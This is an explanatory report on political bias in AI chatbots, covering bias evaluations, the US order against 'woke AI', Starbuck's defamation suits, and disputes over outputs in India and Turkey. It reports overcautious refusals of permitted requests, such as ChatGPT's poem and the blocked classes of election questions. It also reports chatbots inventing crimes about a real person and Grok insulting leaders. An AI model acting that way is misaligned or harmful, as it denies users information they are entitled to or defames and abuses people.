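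OpenAI acknowledged that the raters might be a source of bias. It promised them clearer instructions about controversial figures and said it was working on a way to share aggregate demographic data about them. It also promised users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. Sam Altman, quoted in The Verge, said users should eventually be able to write out their values for the system to follow, because "it should be your AI". That would satisfy a Trump supporter who wants a poem about him, but it doesn't settle how ChatGPT should behave for the many people who never change a setting.

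### Alexa and the missing override

On 3 September 2024 a right-wing account on X posted a video of a woman asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why she should vote for Trump. Alexa declined to promote a party or candidate. When the woman asked the same question about Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent, Alexa called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments". KENS 5's *Yes, Amazon Alexa gave reasons to vote for Harris but not Trump* confirmed that the answers differed.

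Two accounts of the cause fit together. Amazon had written "manual overrides", fixed replies to particular questions, for Trump and Biden. It had not added one for Harris after Biden withdrew in July because so few users were asking about her, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*, which relies on one unnamed source familiar with Amazon's briefing of congressional staff. In 43 days users had asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for Harris 225 times. Without an override, Alexa generated an answer. The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) used internal documents to trace that answer to a language model that Amazon had added the year before to make Alexa more accurate. (Amazon's founder owns the Post.)

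Amazon intended Alexa to refuse to discuss Trump, so the error was its praise of Harris. ChatGPT's error was its refusal, because OpenAI's guidance allowed the poem it wouldn't write. After the fixes, ChatGPT was willing to write both poems, but Amazon had blocked both of Alexa's answers, which left voters with less information.

Fox Business reports that Amazon learned of the fault within an hour of the video appearing and blocked the answer within two hours. Amazon later audited the system and added overrides for every candidate and for some other election questions. Writing a fixed reply is far easier than retraining a model, so the speed doesn't prove that Amazon took the complaint more seriously than OpenAI had.

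Trump's spokesman Steven Cheung accused Amazon of election interference, as did Senator Lindsey Graham in a letter published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Graham: Amazon Alexa’s Political Bias Is Election Interference*. Cheung also argued that Amazon would not have caught the error if nobody had posted about it. He may well be right, since Harris had been in the race for six weeks. Deliberate favouritism is a poor explanation, though, since in October 2023 Alexa had repeatedly told users that the 2020 election was "stolen", Trump's own false claim. Amazon seems to have saved effort by protecting only the questions that users asked most often, and Alexa treated the two candidates differently because their safeguards differed.

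### A slant that both parties see

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested whether models lean one way across many topics by putting 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asking Americans to judge the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations. Participants compared answers head-to-head without knowing which models had written them.

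*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and those of Musk's xAI had the second largest. On average, people's ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

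The questions were mostly about values, so people could judge an answer to be slanted even if it contained no false statements. One question asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people judged the answer to be left-leaning.

The researchers also instructed the models, in one sentence, to be neutral. The new answers described more of the arguments on both sides and used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. People saw less slant in them, especially Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

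In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later round of ratings from late summer 2025. Grok had become the model people rated furthest left. Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that evaluators had judged unslanted. That finding may be partly circular, because people who like an answer are less likely to call it biased. The experiment with neutral instructions is better evidence because the researchers changed the answers.

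If both Democrats and Republicans see a left-wing slant in a chatbot's answers, that is better evidence of a slant than if only Republicans see one, because Democrats have no partisan reason to find fault with answers that favour their own side. A slant that both parties see is also easier to correct without creating a new grievance.

| | Republicans' rating | Democrats' rating | After the move |
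|---|---|---|---|
| Both see a left slant | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 and 0 |
| Only Republicans see a left slant | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.3 and +0.3 |

In the first row, both groups end up closer to neutral, so the change would probably do well on group-aware consensus. In the second, Republicans gain exactly as much as Democrats lose, so the developer has to decide whose judgement counts. The numbers are invented, but the surveys suggest that most American chatbots were in the first situation in 2025. However, some Democrats may have noticed that an answer leaned left and been content with it.

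### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

The test behind the figures OpenAI released in October 2025 starts from 100 topics and asks about each in five ways, from charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives examples about the Mexican border, which range from a complaint about "racist border militarization" to a claim that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 then grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, on five faults:

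- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying it;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that;
- refusing to discuss the subject without a valid reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. GPT-5's 30% reduction is hard to judge, because even the sample answers OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Charged liberal questions pulled the models further from neutrality than charged conservative ones did.

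OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is so small partly because most of the responses counted are about nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes. OpenAI didn't give the share of political answers that are biased, which would be much more useful.

OpenAI's test covers text answers in American English, excludes web search, and doesn't check whether the answers are true. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* (Edwards, 2025) objects that OpenAI's talk of objectivity doesn't match what it measured. Two of the five faults in the test do concern how ChatGPT treats the user's own opinion, so a chatbot that flattered liberals and conservatives equally would do badly on them without leaning either way.

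Anthropic published a paired-prompt test a month later, during what Fortune (2025) described as the Trump administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI". The timing suggests political pressure, although Anthropic had been training Claude on written traits about political fairness since early 2024. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the test has 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as essays, stories and jokes. The requests in each pair come from opposing political sides, such as one about Democrats' healthcare policy and one about Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had helped both sides with similar depth, effort and evidence. A model that wrote three full paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

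Anthropic also counted refusals and how often an answer acknowledged the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged it most often, in 46% of answers. It is debatable whether this is desirable, since under OpenAI's 2022 guidance, a user who asks for one side's argument should get it without qualifiers.

The comparison between companies wasn't quite fair. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that it had recently updated to encourage even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. This may have lowered GPT-5's score by a few points, though Gemini came first without a system prompt. The test also covers mainly American politics and evaluates single answers, so it would not detect a slant that develops over a long conversation.

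Hall, who discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters, argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies shouldn't grade themselves and that models' judgements of political bias often differ from those of Americans. Anthropic anticipated part of this criticism by having other models grade the same answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

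Models used as graders may agree only because they share a blind spot. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, audited 26 models and found that they often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. Labelling articles is a different task from comparing two essays, but these results are a reason to use human judges too. Meta's Llama 4 shows how much the choice of grader can matter. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

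### Results in 2026

Anthropic has kept testing new models. In the summary of its June 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5, it describes the results on bias and integrity as similar to those of earlier models. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a full update of its October 2025 test.

The most informative independent test came from the Washington Post in June 2026. Its reporters asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer contained arguments from the left, the right or both, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The table shows the Post's results alongside Anthropic's. The models are from different generations, so only the broad pattern is worth comparing.

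| Developer | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, November 2025 | Answers with only left-wing arguments in the Post's test, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% |
| xAI | 96% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% |
| Meta | 66% | No result |
| DeepSeek | No result | 70% |
| Gab | No result | 50% |

The four companies in both tests rank in the same order, but the gaps between them are far larger in the Post's test. This is probably because many of Anthropic's requests specify which side to argue, while the Post's do not. Only the Post's test therefore measures a default in the strict sense. Grok, for example, can write equally good essays for Democrats and Republicans and still argue the left's case when the request doesn't specify a side.

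The percentages are all consistent with 30 answers per model. If that was the number, Grok and Claude would have differed by only one answer, which is not meaningful. ChatGPT and Gemini would have differed by 22, far too many to attribute to chance.

In the Post's test of ChatGPT, answers from GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, and only one answer was purely right-wing. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage of such questions among the five faults in its own test. The Post's result is therefore hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the problem as rare and mild, even though GPT-5.5 is newer than the models OpenAI graded.

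Even Arya, a chatbot that Gab advertises as having "conservative principles", leaned left. The Decoder suggests that Grok may have learned from the same data as its rivals, or from their output, and the same could be true of Arya. If so, developers get a left-wing slant by default. But the slant isn't inevitable, as Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Developers can also change a chatbot's slant on a single topic. Grok gave a purely right-wing answer about trans rights, in line with Musk's public position.

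Another 2026 study is less useful for measuring political slant. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and judged that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure counts an answer with a weak source the same as a partisan one. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, which is alarming but isn't evidence of slant in itself.

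### Equal treatment, accuracy or equal satisfaction

These tests give different results partly because they define neutrality differently. Under Anthropic's, a neutral chatbot gives opposing sides equal help. This works well for the death penalty or school vouchers, where people who accept the same facts can still disagree. It works badly when one side is wrong on the facts, because two equally persuasive essays, one arguing that the 2020 election was stolen and one that it wasn't, would get full marks. Anthropic tells Claude to be accurate, but this test doesn't measure accuracy.

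A developer that rewards only balance also risks answers like the one Gemini gave about libertarians and Stalin. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that it was up to each individual to decide.

A second standard is accuracy, and by that standard Musk's objection to Grok's true statement about right-wing political violence should have changed nothing. The Decoder similarly argues that some right-wing positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus, so a chatbot that presented both sides would mislead people.

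But accuracy can't settle questions about values, which made up most of the perceived-slant study. An answer can also be entirely true and still leave out half of the relevant points, as the Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty did. A developer that defends its chatbot as merely accurate should have to show that the disputed answers were about facts.

The perceived-slant study suggests a third standard, under which a default is neutral when people in each party are about equally satisfied with it. The main attraction of this standard is that it takes the judgement away from companies. But people can be satisfied with a wrong answer, as Hall acknowledged to Harrison. Adjusting models to equalise complaints would also give each party a reason to complain more. And a chatbot that guessed each user's politics and agreed with them might satisfy everyone equally without being neutral.

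The sensible course is to judge answers to factual questions by accuracy and answers to questions of value by equal treatment, with satisfaction as a warning that something may be wrong. Hall recommends much the same division in *AI’s Political Architecture*, where he wants models to lay out the competing views when values conflict and to say so plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. This narrows the dispute but does not end it, because the parties also disagree about which questions are factual and which of those the evidence has settled.

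### Approximating neutrality

Some people were already arguing in February 2023 that AI cannot be fully neutral on politics, and their argument is strong. Any answer about immigration has to use some word for people who crossed the border illegally, put one argument before another and leave some views out. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, since silence tends to help whoever benefits from the way things are. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Critics held that many broadcasters avoided such issues instead, much as Alexa now avoids questions about candidates.

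The reply is that a developer can get closer to neutrality without reaching it, and that one default can be measurably less slanted than another. Anthropic makes the related point that models are less likely to pass a test that demands more kinds of balance. A pair of answers with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent checks has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Failing a perfect standard is therefore weak evidence of slant, much weaker than doing worse than Gemini on the same questions.

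The evidence supports this reply for questions of value. A short instruction reduced the slant people perceived, and one major chatbot gives both sides almost every time. But neutral answers can be vague, and some users will want a recommendation.

Companies could also offer several chatbots with different political leanings, so that the market as a whole is neutral. American newspapers once worked roughly like this. In 1870, almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised their connection to a party. Hall sees the appeal, because no single company would dictate values to everyone, but he worries that people would choose an AI that tells them only what they already believe. The Post's results suggest a more basic obstacle, since the arguments from the chatbot with the most openly conservative branding still mostly favored the left.

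Whichever approach a developer takes, it needs to keep checking how people perceive its answers, because political opinion and the models both change. Surveys of 10,000 people are too expensive to run regularly. Hall suggests surveying small groups from time to time and training an AI to predict their reactions, but he told Harrison in 2025 that AI could not yet predict them accurately.

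## The US order against "woke AI" and Robby Starbuck's lawsuits

On 23 July 2025, seventeen months after Google paused Gemini's pictures of people, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order, which doesn't need a vote in Congress. The order cites pictures like Gemini's as a reason not to buy certain AI models. It tells federal agencies to buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if their developers followed two principles.

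### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

Ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

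The neutrality rule covers only what developers do intentionally, so a left-wing slant that a model absorbs from its training data may not breach it. Developers can also comply by publishing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations that reveal their judgments. Google might have satisfied this rule by telling users that Gemini was adding ethnic terms to their requests, but the pictures of soldiers would still have been a problem under the truth-seeking rule.

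The order gives three examples of the behaviour it targets, without naming a company. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two match the reports about Gemini, though the order attributes them to different models. None of the examples shows a right-wing slant, although Grok had praised Hitler on X 15 days before Trump signed the order.

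Pictures are an odd basis for this order because its main requirement covers only large language models, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses". Agencies decide whether to apply the order's principles to separate image generators.

The order binds federal agencies directly and AI companies only through their federal contracts. It says the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market. It gives nobody a right to sue, so a conservative who is offended by ChatGPT at home gains no new claim against OpenAI.

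### What sellers must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, issued instructions on 11 December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an agency buying a language model must request

- the policy on acceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test results;
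- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results of bias tests. The guidance discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

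Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Each contract should let the agency end it if the seller refuses to correct a violation, and under the order the seller then pays for removing the system. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness because a seller can choose the test that favors it. For example, OpenAI could cite its model's high score in Anthropic's test and omit the Washington Post's test, in which ChatGPT did worst.

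### How the neutrality requirement shrank

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, then tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. The wording changed considerably over seven months.

| Document | What it requires on neutrality | Names DEI |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Neutral models, except for judgments that users request or can readily see | Yes |
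| OMB guidance, December 2025 | The same | No |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality, without that exception | Yes |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Sellers must ensure neutrality | No |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Mostly removed | No |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also prohibited an AI system from refusing a government request because of its developer's "discretionary policies". This would have overridden many default refusals, regardless of political slant. GSA dropped the prohibition in June, according to the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). But the revised draft made the neutrality requirement stricter and listed ways a developer might introduce ideology, including its choice of training data and its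 system prompts.

Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to that draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", Will reported in August (*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). GSA announced the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Covington. GSA removed most of the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

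The government can run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. A seller has seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. But if the government ends a contract for cause, the seller's liability for removing the system can't exceed 25% of the value of the affected order.

The order and OMB's guidance still require agencies to address neutrality in their contracts, so some may add their own terms. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow, and the stricter wording could return.

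No agency is known to have cancelled a contract because a model was ideologically biased. In the best-known dispute with a supplier, the administration ordered all federal agencies in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company and the Department of Defense disagreed about military use of its model, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The Pentagon reportedly wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". The dispute was not about political slant, but other suppliers could see from it how quickly they might lose the government's business.

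### Whether developers changed their chatbots

There is little evidence that the order changed any chatbot's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political bias after the order but before OMB's guidance, so the order may have encouraged them to publish. Anthropic's test may also have influenced the guidance, which gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias test. Anthropic had published a test of that kind a month earlier.

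The Post's test took place 11 months after the order, and most of the chatbots still leaned left. The order had evidently not made ChatGPT's public default neutral. It might have reduced the slant, but nobody ran the same test before July 2025.

Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) points out that the government buys enough to affect the whole industry. That is plausible if a developer has to retrain its model to win a contract, because it would probably sell the retrained model to everyone. But a developer could also give agencies a version with a different system prompt and leave the public version unchanged. This cheaper method might be enough, given the effect one sentence had in the study by Westwood and his colleagues.

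### Public money and government pressure

The best argument for the order is that a government must serve citizens of every party. If a veterans' office uses a chatbot to explain benefits, a Republican and a Democrat should get equally good answers, and both pay for it through their taxes. A private company may sell an openly conservative or progressive chatbot, but an agency has no good reason to buy one with a hidden slant. The disclosure rules could also help people who never deal with the government. If xAI had published all of Grok's instructions, outsiders might have noticed before July 2025 that one line told it not to be afraid to offend.

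Critics can reply that the government, as a large customer, can put pressure on speech without passing a law. Trump's remarks at the signing support this concern because they went well beyond what agencies buy. He encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A company hoping for contracts might make its public chatbot more agreeable to the president, and users would have no way to find out why.

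The standard is also vague, and its two principles can conflict. The order counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as DEI. If someone asks a housing agency's chatbot why fewer Black families own homes, an accurate answer would probably mention past discrimination in mortgage lending. That answer would satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but an official could read it as ideological. The seller can't settle the question in advance, because under the June draft the government could keep its tests secret unless it used the results against the seller. A cautious developer might make the chatbot avoid the subject, as Amazon made Alexa avoid discussing political candidates.

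### Whether election winners speak for users

Trump defended the order by saying, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," but he cited no survey. His 2024 election win would be weak evidence for this claim. He won 49.8% of the popular vote on a turnout of about 64%, so about 32% of eligible voters chose him (0.498 × 0.64 ≈ 0.32). They voted on prices, immigration and many other issues, and probably few were thinking about chatbots. ChatGPT's users also include teenagers and hundreds of millions of people in other countries, who had no vote.

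The survey in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant is much better evidence that a majority wants more balanced answers. It supports the general aim of neutrality, but not the order's list of suspect concepts, which the survey didn't cover.

Winning an election gives a president authority over what the government buys, but the next president will have the same authority and could name a different dogma in place of DEI. If developers set their public defaults by such orders, chatbots used in other countries could change after every American presidential election.

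### Starbuck's settlement with Meta

In April 2025 Robby Starbuck, the conservative activist who later praised Grok's reply about Jesus, sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Under a settlement that August, within weeks of Trump's order, Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. It is unconfirmed whether Meta also paid him or changed anything on his advice.

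The settlement addressed political bias, but the lawsuit was about defamation. A false statement that Starbuck joined a riot damages one man's reputation, and the direct remedy is to correct it and compensate him. Bias against conservatives concerns how a system treats a group. A chatbot can defame people of all parties by inventing crimes for them, and it can also be biased without defaming anyone, for example by praising Biden but not Trump.

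One man's experience can't establish bias against a group, and other conservatives hadn't chosen Starbuck to represent them. No Palestinian is known to have received a similar role at Meta after its stickers showed Palestinians with guns. Meta therefore seems more likely to have made the concession to end a politically awkward case than to follow a principle it applies to every group that complains.

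### The case against Google

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* (Feiner) contrasts Google's response with Meta's. The judge's opinion, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), sets out Starbuck's allegations, which remain unproven.

In December 2023, Starbuck learned that Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist, whom Claims Journal (2026) identifies as Richard Spencer. When asked, Bard also generated arguments for executing Starbuck. He complained on X, and a Google employee contacted him that day. He complained again on 22 February 2024, the day Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck sent Google's legal department two letters in the summer of 2025.

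The lawsuit concerns 22 outputs from between 14 August and 17 October. They include false claims that women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had shot a man, and, four times, that he had been involved in the Capitol riot. Google doesn't argue that any of these claims are true. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that Google told the court Starbuck had misused its tools to make them "hallucinate", or invent facts, and had not named anyone who was misled.

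Under Delaware law, defamation has five elements: a defamatory statement, its publication to a third party, a reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. The requirement that the statement refer to the plaintiff distinguishes Starbuck's claim from one brought over offense to a group. A Hindu offended by a joke about Krishna can't meet it because the joke doesn't refer to her.

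Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must also prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. A motive for defaming him, such as political bias, can help prove this. He alleges that Google's AI generated an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. His figure of 2,843,917 users who had received false statements about him also came from the AI.

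Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible, not probable, and she declined to rule out that the AI understood its own design and described it accurately. That is generous to Starbuck, because he also accuses the system of constant fabrication. His warnings to Google are much stronger evidence, because they could show that the company knew about the problem and let it continue.

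The ruling, which seems to be the latest in the case, doesn't establish that Google defamed Starbuck or that its AI is biased. Google conceded only for this motion that an AI's output can be defamatory. Starbuck will eventually need clear and convincing evidence of malice. In a similar case in Georgia, *Walters v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff lost after the two sides exchanged evidence, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. Starbuck says two people asked him about Google's false claims, but his lawyer has acknowledged that they may be difficult to identify.

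The exchange of evidence could uncover internal documents about whether anyone at Google set its AI against conservatives. Researchers could test part of that allegation without a court by repeatedly asking Gemini about 50 conservative and 50 progressive activists of similar fame, then counting the crimes it falsely attributed to each group.

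## Answers that insulted nations or their leaders

President Trump's order applies to the chatbots that federal agencies buy. After Gemini and Grok gave offence in India and Turkey, officials there claimed a wider power to control what an AI product may tell anyone in their country. These complaints came from governments, which can prosecute a company or block its product.

### Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi

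In February 2024, the month of Gemini's pictures of German soldiers, an X user posted its answer to the question of whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. According to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". It listed the Hindu nationalist ideology of his party, the BJP, its crackdown on dissent and its use of violence against religious minorities. Gemini reportedly gave no clear answer to similar questions about Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. (Other accounts name Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, instead of Xi.)

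The comparison with Trump is the stronger part of the complaint. Attributing a disputed label to "some experts" is normal, although Gemini then listed the crackdown and the violence as facts. A supporter of Modi could accept all of that and still ask why Gemini would discuss such accusations against him but not against Trump. However, the evidence is one set of screenshots.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister of state for electronics and IT, wrote on X that the answer directly violated India's rules for online intermediaries and several provisions of the criminal code. The rule he cited, 3(1)(b), concerns what platforms must stop their users from posting. It fits a chatbot badly, because Gemini itself wrote the answer.

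Google replied that it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. The company did not defend the answer or call it false. Chandrasekhar responded that platforms were not exempt from the law. He later told the Times of India that Google had apologised in reply to a government notice, according to Benzinga's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query* (2024). The public statement the Reuters Institute quotes contains no apology.

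### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent platforms an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). Anyone offering an "under-testing / unreliable" AI model to Indian users would need the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and would have to label its output as possibly wrong. Platforms also had to ensure that their systems did not permit "any bias or discrimination" or threaten the electoral process. They had 15 days to report what they had done, and the ministry warned of prosecution.

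The advisory didn't define "unreliable", and Google had just used almost the same word to describe Gemini. It also didn't define "bias", which left the government to judge whether an answer about its own leader was biased.

*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) recounts that start-ups protested that the permission requirement could put them out of business and favour large companies that could afford to comply. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. According to the law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, the new advisory dropped the permission requirement and eased the reporting requirement, so a company could release an unreliable model if it warned users. But the new advisory covered content that was unlawful under any Indian law, not just the IT rules.

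Neither advisory had clear legal force. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that such documents aren't binding rules under Indian law. Google nevertheless announced within weeks of the dispute that it would restrict the election questions Gemini answered, "out of an abundance of caution", including in India, where voting began on 19 April. The restriction also applied outside India, so Google can't have adopted it solely because of Modi. Like Google's response to the complaint about Jesus, it blocked answers to a whole class of questions, including questions about what India's opposition was promising.

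### The Turkish court's order against Grok

In July 2025, Grok answered Turkish users' questions about political and religious figures with vulgar abuse of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother, and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* also lists the Prophet Muhammad among those insulted. The abuse followed the update that preceded Grok's praise of Hitler.

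On 9 July, Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace approved the chief prosecutor's request to restrict the posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that authorities cited insult offences that carry up to four years in prison. The order also relied on Turkey's internet law for the power to block the posts on grounds of public order and national security.

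The Turkish order covered about 50 posts and Grok stayed available, although some headlines described a ban on the chatbot. Turkey's transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, threatened to ban Grok entirely if necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Turkey Slams Musk’s X Over Profanity in Latest Challenge to Grok* (2025) reports that he also threatened to ban X itself.

According to *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban* (2025), in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, Uraloğlu argued that AI is software that acts within limits set by its makers, so it is "unacceptable for it to insult people upon request". Whatever one thinks of Turkey's insult laws, he has a point about responsibility, since xAI had decided how readily Grok would go along with users' prompts.

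X and Musk did not immediately comment publicly on the order. xAI said it was removing "inappropriate posts", but it was referring to Grok's output that week in general. X limited the circulation of the flagged posts inside Turkey, according to *Regulating AI Speech In Turkey* (2025) by the Istanbul law firm ASY Legal. YouTube had done much the same with videos insulting Atatürk.

Later orders had less to do with abuse. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* describes four cases between February 2025 and August 2026, all about allegations involving officials, politicians or public institutions. They concerned

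- a deputy minister's relative who allegedly got a civil service job without taking the required exam;
- alleged stock market manipulation involving another deputy minister;
- an academic appointment at a university named after Erdoğan;
- alleged fake diplomas at a university linked to the wife of a politician allied with Erdoğan's party.

It is hard to see how a disputed pharmacy appointment threatens national security, even if the allegations are false. The first case also predates the July order, which Reuters reported as Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool. In September 2025 another order covered Grok's entire X account, but nobody had enforced it by August 2026.

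According to ASY Legal, a bill introduced in late 2025 would go further by treating a user who directs an AI system to produce unlawful speech as the main offender and by increasing penalties for developers whose design or training enabled some offences. If it passed, a Turkish user might be prosecuted for asking a question that Grok answered rudely.

Grok also insulted Polish politicians that week, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk. Poland's digitisation minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate and possibly fine X. He argued that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". That rules out a right for Grok to swear at Tusk, but it doesn't address the interest Grok's users have in asking about their leaders and reading the answers.

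### Two Chinese cases

The Chinese cases involve domestic companies. In 2023 iFlytek, which makes speech and AI software, faced a controversy over one of its learning devices. In 2024 a children's watch from 360, a security software company, gave an answer that demeaned Chinese people. The exact outputs, the companies' apologies and explanations, and the effect on their business are unconfirmed. Whether officials applied China's rules on generative AI is also unconfirmed.

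Even a full account of the watch case might reveal little about 360's motives. A Chinese parent, most of the company's other customers and the Chinese state would all want an insult to Chinese people removed, so a company would make the same change whether it was trying to satisfy any one of them or just obeying the law.

### When the offended party holds power

Choosing defaults by majority preference tends to work against minorities. It favours Turks who revere Atatürk if only people in Turkey are counted, but Turkey has about 1% of the world's population, so a developer that counted all its users might reach the opposite result. Limiting a change to Turkey avoids this conflict, but Turks who disagree with the majority then can't get the original answer.

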